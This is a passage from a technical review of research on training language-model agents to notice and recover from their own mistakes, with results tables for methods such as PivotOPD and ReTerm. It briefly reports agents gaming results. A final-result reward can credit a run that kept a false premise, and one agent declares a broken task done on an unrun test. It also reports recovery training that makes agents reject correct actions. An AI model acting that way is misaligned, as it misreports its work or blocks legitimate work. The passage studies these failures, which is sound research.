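| After learning from the teacher's own drafts and revisions | 45.5% | 60.2% | 27% |
| After also learning from the teacher's revisions of student drafts | 48.7% | 67.0% | 36% |
| After also learning from the student's own best revisions | 48.2% | 69.2% | 41% |
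| Teacher | 29.6% | 63.9% | 49% |

The first stage of training mostly improved the first draft. The first draft hardly changed in the next two stages, so most of the further gain came from better repair. The teacher's 49% is not directly comparable because the teacher failed on more first drafts, some of which were probably easier to fix.

Zhang and colleagues also gave differently trained students the same flawed drafts to revise. Students trained on the teacher's revisions of student drafts did better than students trained only on the teacher's revisions of its own drafts. Since all the students revised the same drafts, the difference can't be due to some making fewer mistakes in their first drafts. This is good evidence that practice on a student's own mistakes teaches it to fix mistakes.

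However, the task makes repair unusually simple. The agent gets feedback from the simulator on how well each draft did, then rewrites the whole program, so nothing from the old draft has to remain. It never has to suspect that an apparent success is a mistake, or clean up anything outside the file.

### From small students to the strongest models

Nearly all of these students have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and many of their failures are basic. Before training, Li and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter student submitted a fix in only 52.1% of its runs, and plain imitation raised that to 97.6%. A strong model that already finishes its work has less to gain from this kind of training, and its remaining mistakes may be harder for a teacher to spot.

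Teachers can also miss the student's mistakes. In one set of runs collected by Lauffer and colleagues, only 62.3% passed the tests, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved the same kinds of tasks before. The researchers then removed the failed runs, so the student trained only on runs that the teacher had rescued or that had not gone badly wrong. This filter would usually have removed runs in which a false premise misled both models.

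The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to use as a teacher, but an automatic check can sometimes replace the teacher. In the last stage of LLM4Cov, the student trained on its own revisions, selected by the simulator, and ended 5.3 points above its teacher. But when Lauffer and colleagues trained their larger student on its own successful runs, it got much worse. This may be because LLM4Cov picked the revisions that most improved a bad draft, while a software run that passes can still contain many useless or mistaken turns, and the student learns to imitate them all.

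Hints are another option, since they let a model teach itself using something a person knows. A person first has to find the mistake, and the automatic reviewer then has to recognise it in other runs. This is practical when an agent forgets to print a value, but much harder when its false premise leads to a finished task that looks correct.

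## Do recovery demonstrations teach recovery?

A hint can help only if someone has already found the mistake. Hu and colleagues could find mistakes automatically because they knew the correct values in their workflows. They turned the failures into recovery demonstrations, which are training examples that start after a mistake and show how to finish the task from there. A mid-sized model trained on these examples detected inherited mistakes much more often and repaired more of the damage, but it still almost never completed the task.

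### From a failed run to a demonstration

The collection, CUA-Recovery-Train, came out in October 2026. It has 8,577 examples from 377 desktop workflows, none of which appear in the test set that an earlier section described. The starting points come from much the same process as those in the test set, with up to six for each failed run. To get the correct values, a language model first describes each short task as a graph of operations, with the data that each one reads and writes, and a program runs the graph on a fresh copy of the machine. Hu and colleagues then turn the starting points into training examples like this:

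1. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model that will later train on the data, continues from each point with a hint that names the wrong step. If eight attempts fail, the next hint adds the observation that contradicts the step. After eight more failures, a third hint also identifies the affected data.
2. If all 24 attempts fail, a teacher model gets one attempt with the third hint.
3. A checking program examines the result. The first continuation that passes becomes the training example, without the hint and without anything in the text that came from it.

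Training is then behaviour cloning on the continuation alone. The history still contains the mistake, but nothing tells the model that it is there.

The base model wrote at least 61% of these examples itself, since Hu and colleagues list 3,350 attempts by the teacher and each could produce at most one example. The base model could evidently repair many failures when given a hint about where to look, which fits the earlier finding that small agents often fail to recover from situations they could still have saved.

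The data have two possible weaknesses. A continuation written with a hint may question an earlier step without any apparent reason once the hint is removed, which is the usual risk when a teacher has information the model lacks. The checking program may also accept wrong results. When Hu and colleagues planted 17,857 wrong values in candidate workflows, the built-in checks caught only 31% of them, and a comparison with the correct results caught another 36%. They later dropped the workflows that caught too few, but the filter for training examples uses only the final built-in check, so some "verified" recoveries may still contain an error.

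### What the model gained

To test whether recovery examples had a distinct effect, Hu and colleagues trained a second copy of the base model on successful runs of the same workflows, with the same number of tokens. The first three result columns in the table come from takeovers of the base model's own failed runs, averaged over the six takeover points. Odysseys is a set of 200 tasks on live websites, outside the training environment. Agents had three tries at each task.

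| Training data | Noticed the mistake | Requirements met after takeover | Completed after takeover | Completed from a clean start, MyPCBench | Completed from a clean start, Odysseys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recovery demonstrations | 35.2% | 16.1% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

The best evidence in the study is the control, in which extra practice on successful runs produced only about a quarter of the gain in awareness. Most of that gain therefore depended on the recovery examples. The extra practice produced about half of the gain in requirements met, perhaps because an agent that is better at the tasks meets more requirements even when it never finds the mistake.

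The two training sets differ in more than the presence of mistakes, though. The recovery demonstrations and the test both start partway through a run, so the model has to continue from a long history, while the successful runs start at the beginning. Some of the advantage may therefore come from practice at continuing a run. The recovery examples may also have suited the model better because it wrote most of them, especially if stronger agents produced the successful runs. A control that started partway through correct runs would separate the effect of practice at continuing a run from the effect of seeing mistakes.

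The trained model still rarely recovered completely, and its success depended on how early it took over. It completed 4.7% of the tasks when it took over immediately after the mistake and 1.8% when it took over 15 steps later. When it took over 20 or more steps after the mistake, it completed none of the tasks its base model had failed. By then, the screenshot of the mistake was at or beyond the edge of the 20 screenshots the model could see.

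The same trained model could sometimes recover late, completing 15.2% of Kimi-K3's failed runs when it took over 20 steps after the mistake. Kimi-K3 is a much stronger agent and had probably done more of the work correctly, so there was less left to do. Kimi-K3 itself completed 23.1% from the same states. The trained model did better than Kimi-K3 at earlier takeover points, completing 16.6% of the runs compared with Kimi-K3's 11.6% when taking over immediately after the mistake.

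As with the students in the previous section, the gains from a clean start may come from fewer mistakes rather than better recovery, because each continuation also shows a lot of ordinary, competent work.

### Planting mistakes instead of collecting them

Collecting real failures takes a lot of resources, so several groups insert mistakes into successful runs instead. *GUI-Reflection* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this for phone agents without running a phone.

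In the first, a language model rewrites the instruction so that a recorded action becomes wrong. For example, if the recording shows someone opening the alarm settings, the new instruction might ask for the timer. The recording already includes the screen that follows, so the language model only has to write the next step, in which the agent recognises the mistake and goes back or corrects it. In the second, the researchers keep the instruction but insert an action that does nothing, such as scrolling down at the bottom of a page, and then add a remark about it to the agent's reasoning at the next step.

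An agent with 8 billion parameters completed 14.58% of a set of harder phone tasks without training examples of recovery from planted mistakes, and 23.61% with them. Adding corrections of the agent's own mistakes raised the score to 34.72%. A language model produced these by finding the first wrong step in each of the agent's failed runs and writing a correction. The further gain suggests that planted mistakes had not taught the agent everything it needed. But the last stage also used failed runs that the previous version had thrown away, so the gain may come partly from having more data.

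In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) planted failures in the agent's tools, such as timeouts and malformed data. They cut each recorded run at the failure and had GPT-5 write a repair, which produced more than 50,000 examples. While working, the trained agent also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and applies the remedy recorded for it.

With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, this agent recovered from 89.68% of failures, compared with 32.76% for an agent trained only on successful runs. Without the lookup, it recovered from 61.4%, so the training accounts for about half of the improvement. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the training alone didn't help. The agent recovered from 48.6% of failures without the lookup, compared with 49.2% for the one trained only on successful runs. GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results, so we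 don't know how well the method works with real tools. A timeout is also much easier to notice than a false premise.

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) plants mistakes for a different purpose. Its method trains a model to prefer the expert's action to a wrong action that the model is likely to choose in the same situation. In some examples, the method first inserts a pointless tool call and an error message into the history. The expert's next action stays the same, except that a short remark before it says the last call failed. The agent has nothing to undo and does not need to change its plan.

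Leaving out these examples lowered a 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy only from 90.9% to 89.2% on ordinary tool-use tasks, but from 85.5% to 78.5% on versions with changes such as renamed tools and reworded prompts. The examples seem to teach the model to ignore irrelevant changes in its context. That may be useful to an agent with a messy history, but the test did not measure recovery.

Zhu and colleagues (2026) developed TermiGen for command-line agents. According to *Meta-Task* (2026), several language-model agents generate its training tasks in stages. TermiGen then plants errors to create recovery examples for supervised training. *ReTerm* (2026) contrasts this with its approach, which trains agents on their own failures.

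### Searching for natural mistakes

Agent-R (Yuan et al., 2025) collects an agent's failed attempts as it searches for solutions, trains the agent on recoveries from them, and repeats the process with the improved agent. Bu and colleagues adopted Agent-R's practice of mixing recovery examples with ordinary ones and built a larger system that looks for new mistakes.

For each of 20,000 desktop tasks, an agent first makes four attempts. These form a tree, because they all start from the same state and later attempts can branch off from any point. The system then extends the tree for 32 rounds. In each round, it picks a promising state on a successful branch and lets the agent continue from there, in the hope that it will go wrong in a new way. It scores each state $i$ by

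$$f_i = (1-r_i) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(V_{p(i)}+1)}{V_i+1}}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the share of the agent's proposed next actions that a critic model rates as correct. If it rates three out of four as correct, the first term is 0.25. $V_i$ and $V_{p(i)}$ count how often the system has branched from this state and from the one before it, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours states where the agent often goes wrong, and the second favours states that the system has rarely branched from.

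The system also picks a failed branch in each round. A language model compares it with neighbouring attempts, finds the likely mistake and writes advice. The system restores the machine to that point, and an agent continues with the advice. In one case, an agent had already finished a task in the language settings when it removed English from the list. Two steps later, the agent was advised to add English back, and the new attempt succeeded.

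Bu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 800,000 single steps from such trees, 80,000 of which showed the agent correcting a mistake. It completed 47.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, compared with 34.1% for OpenCUA-32B, a model of the same size. When given control of a task five steps after a mistake, their model completed 33.2% and OpenCUA-32B completed 25.9%.

Smaller experiments with 100,000 training steps tested the two parts of the search separately. With ordinary repeated attempts only, a 7-billion-parameter model completed 12.1% of tasks after taking over from a mistake. Looking for new mistakes raised this to 14.4%, advice-guided repairs to 18.1%, and both together to 22.1%. All versions used the same number of training steps containing corrections, so the gain comes from better examples.

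### Do natural mistakes teach more?

Planted mistakes usually differ in kind from the ones agents make naturally. Hu and colleagues sampled 100 trajectories from *GUI-Reflection* and classed 71.2% of the root causes as execution errors, such as clicking the wrong button. Execution errors made up 84.3% of root causes in a sample from AgentNet, a collection of human demonstrations that keeps the people's mistakes. They made up only 19.1% in the failed runs of the team's own six agents, where most failures came from planning or perception. An agent that practises only on execution errors therefore encounters few false premises.

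None of these studies compares planted and natural mistakes in equal amounts. Bu and colleagues come closest by comparing human mistakes with agents' mistakes. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on four mixtures of 100,000 steps each.

| Ordinary steps | Steps that correct a mistake | Noticed the mistake | Completed after takeover | Completed OSWorld tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 from people | None | 15.6% | 10.4% | 15.3% |
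| 90,000 from people | 10,000 after human mistakes | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| 90,000 from people | 10,000 after agents' mistakes | 26.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| 90,000 from agents | 10,000 after agents' mistakes | 32.1% | 22.1% | 21.4% |

The second and third rows differ in only a tenth of the data. Adding corrections of human mistakes raised completion after takeover by about 1 percentage point, and replacing them with corrections of agents' mistakes raised it by another 8.

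This is good evidence that the choice of recovery examples matters, but it doesn't show that the source of the mistakes is the reason, because the corrections also differ in quality. In AgentNet, a model writes each reflection by comparing the screens before and after a single step, while Bu and colleagues used advice based on several attempts at the same task. Their test may also favour their own data, because some of the same agents produced mistakes for both the training set and the test. This objection applies less to the smaller gain on OSWorld as a whole.

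The "natural" mistakes in this experiment came from three other models rather than the student, but the student still benefited. Hu and colleagues likewise collected failures from six agents to train one. Different agents seem to share enough mistakes for such training to transfer, but these results don't show how much a student would gain from practising only on its own mistakes.

### Why the loss should skip the mistake

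A recovery demonstration contains at least one action that the student should not learn. Suppose 100 training runs pass through the same situation. In 90 of them the agent acts correctly, and in the other 10 it makes a mistake and later recovers. If the model gives the mistake probability $p$, its average loss in this situation is

$$-0.9\log(1-p) - 0.1\log p,$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.1$. The model therefore learns to make the mistake in one run out of ten. If it then recovers half the time, it has learned to fail in 5% of runs. If the loss skips the mistaken action, only the correct action remains as a target, and $p$ can fall to zero. The model still reads the mistake as part of the history, so it can learn what to do next.

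The results for the towel-folding robot and for Lauffer and colleagues' larger student fit this, since both did worse when training also covered what came before the correction.

Skipping everything before the takeover still leaves some mistakes in the training data. If the final result passes, Hu and colleagues train on the whole continuation, including any wrong turns. Bu and colleagues instead use two critic models to filter individual steps, removing wrong steps from successful runs and keeping good steps from failed ones. The critics agreed with people on about 90% of steps, so this filter also lets some mistakes through.

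Skipping the mistake also means the example doesn't show the student what it should have done instead. Wu and colleagues deal with this by making two examples from each of their agent's mistakes. One shows the right action at the point where the agent went wrong, and the other shows how to correct the mistake one step later.

### Does this training make agents doubt correct work?

Every example in CUA-Recovery-Train and every case in the matching test has a mistake in its history, so a model could score well on awareness by learning to suspect a problem whenever it takes over a run. Hu and colleagues did not test the trained model on histories without mistakes, so part of the rise from 19.9% to 35.2% could come from unfounded suspicion. The better scores from a clean start are reassuring, because an agent that constantly questioned correct work would probably complete fewer tasks.

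Wu and colleagues measured false alarms directly, though in a simpler setting. They showed models two consecutive phone screens and asked whether the action between them had achieved a stated purpose. After ordinary training on phone and computer screens, their model recognised only 21.6% of failed actions but accepted 94.4% of successful ones. When training also included this kind of question, the model recognised 93.5% of failed actions and accepted 81.6% of successful ones. Overall accuracy rose from 58.0% to 87.6%, but the model rejected successful actions about three times as often.

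Whether that is a good trade depends on how often actions fail. Suppose 5 actions out of 100 fail and the agent checks all of them. With the extra training, it catches nearly all 5 failures instead of about 1, but it also rejects about 17 correct actions instead of 5. Most of its alarms are false. If the agent responds by looking at the screen again, each false alarm adds a step or two, but if it undoes the action, it may cancel a correct order or send a message twice.

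Too many examples of self-correction can also lower overall performance. Bu and colleagues varied the share of these examples in the training data while keeping the total fixed. OSWorld success peaked at 21.4% when one step in ten showed a correction. At three in ten, it fell to 14.8%, below the score with no corrections. Their finished model also sometimes used up its steps by reflecting too much.

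This does not contradict the clean-start gains from CUA-Recovery-Train, where every example involves a mistake. Bu and colleagues count single steps in which the agent corrects itself, whereas a demonstration by Hu and colleagues covers the rest of the task and can consist mostly of ordinary work. Hu and colleagues could measure how many false alarms the training causes by having the trained model take over correct runs at similar points and counting how often it reports a problem.

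## Can reinforcement learning or distillation teach recovery from the agent's own failures?

Most recovery demonstrations come from failures that researchers collected before training. As the agent improves, it starts to fail in other ways, and a fixed collection covers fewer of its mistakes. Reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation avoid this problem because the agent keeps producing new attempts during training. But both methods change the probabilities of actions the agent has taken, and an agent stuck on a false premise may almost never try the action that would let it recover.

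### What a group of attempts can teach

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, is a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. The agent attempts the same task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training compares each attempt with the rest of its group. In the notation of *ReTerm*, attempt $i$ has the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)+\delta},$$

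where $R_i$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes every action in the attempt more likely, and a negative one makes every action less likely.

If one of the eight attempts in a group passes, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The passing attempt gets an advantage of about 2.6, and each failing attempt gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

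Now suppose that the agent has made a mistake and that the action that would start the repair has a probability of 0.005. Even if all eight attempts reach this point, the chance that at least one of them takes the action is

$$1-0.995^8\approx 3.9\%.$$

About 96% of groups contain no example of the repair. In the other 4%, the attempt that makes the repair still has to finish the task to earn its reward. If the repair takes two such unlikely actions in a row, only about one group in 5,000 contains it.

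He and colleagues prove a general version of this. A model gives each action a raw score and turns the scores into probabilities. When training samples actions from the agent itself, the expected change in the score of action $a$ is

$$p(a)\,\bigl(w(a)-\bar w\bigr),$$

where $p(a)$ is the action's probability, $w(a)$ is its training signal and $\bar w$ is the average signal. For the same signal, an action with a probability of 0.005 gets a hundredth of the push that it would get at 0.5. Larger groups make the estimate less noisy, but they don't make the expected push any bigger.

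Even when an attempt includes a recovery, GRPO gives every step in it the same credit, including the mistake. This should even out over many groups, since attempts that avoid the mistake usually pass more often. But if the only passing attempt in a group made the mistake and recovered, training on that group makes both the mistake and the recovery more likely.

### What the teacher's scores leave out

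In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores every token the student writes, so the student can learn even when no attempt passes. A failed attempt can provide thousands of useful corrections.

He and colleagues checked whether this repairs pivotal mistakes, meaning those that take the agent further from the goal. They trained Qwen3-8B for 120 steps in ALFWorld, the simulated household from their replay experiment. The teacher was a copy of the model that also saw advice drawn from earlier attempts. On 140 held-out tasks, the failure rate fell from 79% to 56%, but failures after a pivotal mistake fell only from 51% to 49% of tasks. Nearly all the improvement came from runs in which the agent never moved away from the goal but ran out of turns, which fell from 28% to about 6% of tasks.

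Distillation had suppressed the original mistakes. At the decisive turns, the median probability of the mistaken action dropped from 99.9% to below 0.001%. The right action became about ten billion times more likely but stayed under 1% at every one of these turns because it had started so low. Most of the probability had gone to actions other than these two. *UOPD* (2026) also describes how the method can make a sampled bad action rarer without directly giving the student a better one.

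The teacher's scores may also become less reliable after a mistake. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) notes that an early error can lead to histories unlike those on which the teacher is reliable. *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* (2026) measured this on customer-service tasks, with a 4-billion-parameter student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher's scores for the student's tokens dropped at the first wrong action, and the drop depended on that action, not on how long the run had lasted. Within a single turn, however, the scores rose as the student's text grew, so they became worse at separating good continuations from bad ones. After a long, confident argument from a false premise, the teacher may score the next sentence as if the premise were true.

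Another problem, according to Li and colleagues, is that weak students' early attempts at long tasks often fail so soon that the teacher's guidance is wasted on runs that had no chance of success.

### Two directions of the KL divergence

The usual form of on-policy distillation minimises the reverse KL divergence. The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

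The probabilities in $P$ also serve as the weights, so the order matters. In reverse KL, $P$ is the student's distribution, so actions the student rarely takes get almost no weight, and the student mainly learns which of its usual actions the teacher would avoid. Forward KL uses the teacher's distribution as $P$. It is large when the teacher often takes actions that the student rarely takes, so the student has to learn the full range of the teacher's actions.

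Suppose that after a mistake the teacher takes the recovery action with probability 0.9 and the student with probability 0.005, and treat all other actions as one. Using natural logarithms, the reverse KL is 2.26, and it pushes the score of the recovery action up by

$$0.005\times\left(\log\frac{0.9}{0.005}+2.26\right)\approx 0.037.$$

Forward KL pushes it up by $0.9-0.005=0.895$, about 24 times as much as reverse KL does. If the student's probability were ten times lower, the push from reverse KL would shrink to about 0.005, while the push from forward KL would hardly change.

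Forward KL therefore suits recovery much better, but it needs examples of what the teacher would do in situations the student's mistakes create. DAgger collects such examples.

### Training on the turns after the mistake

PivotOPD, which He and colleagues published in September 2026, uses reverse KL at the mistake and forward KL after it. It adds both to ordinary reinforcement learning:

1. The student attempts each task eight times, and the results give the usual group advantages.
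2. A larger teacher model reads each finished attempt and its outcome, picks up to five turns where the student may have gone wrong, and names a better action for each. If the student did something else, the turn counts as pivotal.
3. To prevent the mistake, a frozen copy of the student receives the better action as a hint and rescores what the student wrote at that turn. A reverse KL loss moves the student towards the hinted copy.
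4. To teach recovery, the mistake stays in place and the teacher names the next action from the resulting situation. The hinted copy writes a response that leads to that action, and the student learns to produce the response without the hint, through a forward KL loss. The software discards responses that mention the hint.
5. If there is a second recovery turn, the software carries out the first recovery action in a copy of the environment and the teacher names another.

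The teacher supplies only the actions, and a copy of the student writes the reasoning. This keeps the training text close to what the student would write by itself.

In step 2 the teacher knows how the attempt ended, so its advice may name an action that the student had no way of choosing at the time. In step 4 the teacher sees only what the student sees, and its instructions don't mention a mistake, so any recovery action it names is one that a stronger agent would choose on the same evidence.

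To check the teachers, He and colleagues used ALFWorld's own solver, which has access to every object's location and played no part in the training. In 77.8% of failed attempts with a pivotal mistake, the teacher flagged at least one turn within one turn of the first such mistake. Picking the same number of turns at random did so in about 31%.

To measure recovery, they ran several versions of Qwen3-8B from the point just after each of the 72 pivotal mistakes from the earlier replays, eight times each.

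| Training | Completed the task after the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3% |
| Standard on-policy distillation | 20.3% |
| PivotOPD without recovery turns | 45.8% |
| PivotOPD | 72.7% |

The recovery turns added 26.9 percentage points. All the versions started after the same mistakes, so the gain can't come from making fewer mistakes. The full method did better than the untrained model on 60 of the 72 mistakes and worse on none.

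The effect on ordinary task success was much smaller. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student, PivotOPD completed 73.7% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 72.5% for a version without recovery turns. One likely reason is that the 72 mistakes came from an untrained model, and an agent that has learned to avoid such mistakes seldom needs to recover from them. He and colleagues had also made the prevention training much stronger in the version without recovery turns, to keep the comparison fair. Recovery turns seemed to matter more in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where they raised the best validation score by 21.5 points.

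The method's performance depends on the choice of recovery loss and where the hints are placed. Switching the recovery loss from forward to reverse KL lowered ALFWorld success from 73.7% to 64.5%, about the same as training on recovery alone (64.7%). Placing the hints at random turns lowered it to 62.6%.

PivotOPD also raised a Nemotron model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 3.2 points, compared with 0.2 for standard on-policy distillation. In this experiment, He and colleagues had switched off the recovery turns. The teacher reviewed only the last action of one failed attempt per task, so there were no later turns in which to teach recovery. The result therefore supports only the preventive half of the method.

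The test of recovery itself used ALFWorld, a forgiving environment that lists the permitted actions at every turn and usually lets the agent put back whatever it picked up. The training also covered only the first two turns after a mistake, so we can infer little from it about recovery from a false premise that stays hidden for 17 steps. Longer recoveries would take more time to train, because the software has to replay the whole attempt to reach each later turn. Going from one recovery turn to two raised the extra training time from 12% to 94%, not counting the teacher's review.

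### From second answers to broken machines

Using reinforcement learning to teach self-correction goes back to SCoRe, which Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues introduced in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). According to He and colleagues, SCoRe trains a model to revise its answer over several attempts. It works on reasoning problems, where a wrong first answer changes nothing outside the text.

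Later methods start the attempts from inside a failure. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) does this for problems that a model already solves nearly every time. Such problems give GRPO little to learn from, because when every attempt in a group passes, the advantages are all zero. The trainer cuts off a wrong answer partway and makes the model continue from there. One version chooses the cut so that the model succeeds about half the time. A group of eight then contains both passes and failures more than 99% of the time, so nearly every group provides a training signal for recovering from a bad start.

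ReTerm, released in October 2026, applies the idea to command-line agents, whose failures leave damage behind. Its training has a supervised stage and a reinforcement stage. The supervised stage uses recovery demonstrations:

1. The student, Qwen3.5-9B, attempts tasks in a virtual machine. Before the hidden tests run, the software saves the state of the machine, so the tests can't disturb it.
2. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, takes over the machines from failed attempts, with the student's full history. It knows that the attempt failed but not which tests it failed. Its instructions tell it to inspect what the student left behind, reread the task, work out what went wrong, and decide what to keep, repair or discard.
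3. Filters keep a recovery only if it passes the tests, uses the tools in the right format, respects the task's restrictions and contains no pointless loops. About 10,000 remain.
4. The student trains on about 6,000 of them, with the loss covering only the teacher's part. The other 4,000 supply tasks for the next stage.

In the reinforcement stage, the student attempts tasks from the start. Whenever a group of attempts contains a failure, the software saves the history and the machine's state from one failed attempt as a new recovery task. The student later makes 16 separate attempts to continue from that point. Each update combines eight ordinary groups with two recovery groups.

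Recovery tasks wait in a queue, newest first. The queue provides tasks for training when a batch produces few failures. When it is full, the software drops the oldest tasks because they come from an earlier version of the student that made different mistakes.

This arrangement deals with the problem of shared credit. All 16 attempts inherit the same mistakes, so the advantages compare only the continuations, and the loss excludes the history. It doesn't fully solve the problem of rare actions. If each attempt has a 0.005 probability of a successful recovery, a group of 16 has less than an 8% chance of containing one. The demonstrations help because a student that has learned from a teacher's recoveries is more likely to produce its own.

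### What ReTerm gained

ReTerm solved 34.8% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a newer version of the command-line benchmark from earlier sections. The untrained Qwen3.5-9B solved 20.2%. The supervised stage alone reached 25.8%, and using ordinary GRPO in place of the recovery version reached 28.0%, about six tasks fewer than ReTerm.

After ReTerm's training, the model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, also rose from 73.3% to 93.3%, although those problems don't involve repairing a damaged machine. The training evidently improved the model's reasoning in general, which may also explain some of the improvement on Terminal-Bench.

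A language model sorted the errors in the Terminal-Bench runs into five types (planning, tool use, implementation, verification and resource management) and judged whether the agent had recovered, and people checked its verdicts. ReTerm recovered more often than both the untrained model and the one trained with ordinary GRPO for all five types, but its recovery rate was at most 32% for every type except tool use. Tool-use errors are mostly bad commands, which tend to produce an error message. False premises belong mainly under planning and verification, where recovery remained uncommon.

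The judging rules may slightly favour ReTerm. The judge can't call an error unresolved if the run passed the official tests, so an agent that passes more often for any reason will tend to get a higher recovery rate.

A more important limit is that the agent doesn't have to notice during training that anything is wrong. Each recovery task begins with a message that reads "Your previous attempt failed" and adds that nobody has reset the environment and that some changes may need repair. The agent practises finding the source of the failure, repairing its effects and continuing. Once deployed, it would get such a message only if something else had checked its work.

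Some of the practice may carry over anyway, because the runs in the error analysis were first attempts. One of the published cases also shows an agent giving up a false premise. The task was to write a web page that would still open a pop-up by itself after passing through a filter. The untrained model had written a link that needed a click. It ran a test script, which finished without an error, and concluded that the page worked. When the model trained with ordinary GRPO took over, it accepted that conclusion and declared the task done. The ReTerm model eventually suspected that the script had never run a test, loaded the page in a real browser and found that no pop-up appeared. This took about 30 turns, and its next version of the page also didn't work in the part of the run that the paper prints.

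### Training the agent to reconsider unprompted

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) tries to train agents to reconsider after a mistake. It finds likely mistakes by comparing attempts at the same task that begin identically but end with different scores, and by looking for places where an agent has gone in a circle. A stronger model writes a hint about what to reconsider, the software restores the environment after the mistake, and the agent continues with the hint. The advantage of the new attempt depends on how much its score improves on the original. Training then removes the hint, so the agent has to learn to reconsider without one.

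The experiments tested Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks of multi-turn tool use. In one run, the trained agent converted 20,000 yuan into 2,857.14 dollars and then set a spending limit of 20,000. The tool accepted the number without returning an error. On the next turn, the agent pointed out its mistake and set the limit to 2,857.14.

On average, though, recovery improved only slightly. A language model judged which errors the agents later corrected. Compared with Reinforce++, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, the new method raised the share of errors corrected by 2.5 percentage points and the share of faulty runs in which the agent corrected every error by 2.7 points. The overall task score rose from 41.3 to 45.4. Of that gain, 1.9 points came from a better way of assigning credit within ordinary attempts, before Li and Cai added any recovery attempts.

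*Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (2026) presents PivoARL, a method that finds the decisive mistake in a failed attempt and lets the agent retry that step, keeping the correct steps before it. This saves a lot of repeated work, but the agent only practises making the right choice at that step and never has to deal with the consequences of the wrong one.

### Does ordinary reinforcement learning already do this?

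Developers of large reasoning models already use reinforcement learning on a far larger scale than these experiments. If ordinary training taught recovery as a by-product, special methods would be less necessary. Two studies of small models found conflicting evidence on whether it does.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with ordinary GRPO, then inserted a wrong action into a run and let the trained and untrained models continue from the same point. In FrozenLake, a grid-crossing game, the trained model succeeded 51.3% of the time and the untrained one 38.6%. In a coding task with repeated submissions, the figures were 38.5% and 22.9%.

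The improvement was mainly in recovery. The researchers also compared the two models' next actions in identical situations, sampling 16 actions from each model every time. In ordinary situations, the trained model chose the better action slightly less than half the time (42.8% in FrozenLake and 46.8% in coding), but just after an inserted error, it did so about two-thirds of the time. In the two-state chain from the theory section, training had raised the chance of getting back on track but had not lowered the chance of falling off it.

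An agent like that needs enough turns to correct itself. With a quarter of the usual turns, the trained model solved 29.2% of the coding tasks within eight tries, compared with 34.0% for the untrained model. With all the turns, the trained model solved 59.0% and the untrained model 48.3%. Zhu and colleagues warn against relying on later correction where actions are irreversible. When they varied the number of turns during training and told the model how many it had left, it solved 38.1% with a quarter of the turns and 61.2% with all of them.

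Li and Cai found that ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the number of errors Qwen3-8B made but left the share it recovered from largely unchanged.

The two results may be compatible. Zhu and colleagues inserted the same errors for both models, while Li and Cai counted each model's own errors. If training removes the errors that are easiest to fix, the remaining ones are harder, and the recovery rate can stay flat even if the model gets better at recovering. The inserted errors were single wrong actions in tasks that give quick feedback, so they were easier to detect than most false premises.

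The evidence for large reasoning models is indirect, because none of these studies starts the same large model from the same mistakes before and after its reinforcement learning. In the study by Duan and colleagues, a newer Claude model recovered more often than an older one, but the two may have differed in much besides reinforcement learning. The strongest agents in the takeover tests did not recover reliably, whatever training they had received.

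GRPO might improve recovery unevenly because it can reinforce a recovery only when one occurs in the group of attempts it samples. If an agent already recovers from a certain kind of error in 10% of attempts, a group of eight contains at least one recovery 57% of the time, and training can quickly build on it. If the agent recovers in 0.5% of attempts, only 4% of groups contain a recovery. Agents respond to error messages far more often than to inconsistent content, so ordinary reinforcement learning should improve recovery from visible errors first and from hidden false premises last.

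More attempts and more varied tasks would produce some of the rare recoveries, but training also has to reward them. If the reward depends only on the final result, an attempt can earn full reward without correcting its false premise. In the chat run, an agent that got the repository's location from somebody else and started the server would have earned the same reward whether or not it had restored the administrator's name.

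## When is it better to catch or undo the mistake from outside the model?

A reward based only on the final result can leave a false premise undetected, and a deployed agent can miss it too. A developer can instead leave the agent's weights unchanged and add an external aid, such as a second model that reviews its work or software that restores an earlier state. These aids also suit the strongest models, which have no stronger teacher to learn from. But they add to the cost of every task, whereas training is a one-time cost.

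### Finding the mistake in a finished run

Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models as judges of long runs. The models could read each run to the end, but they found the first mistake in fewer than a third of the runs, though they often came close. GPT-5.5, for example, picked the exact step in 21.9% of the faulty software runs and came within three steps in 48.7%.

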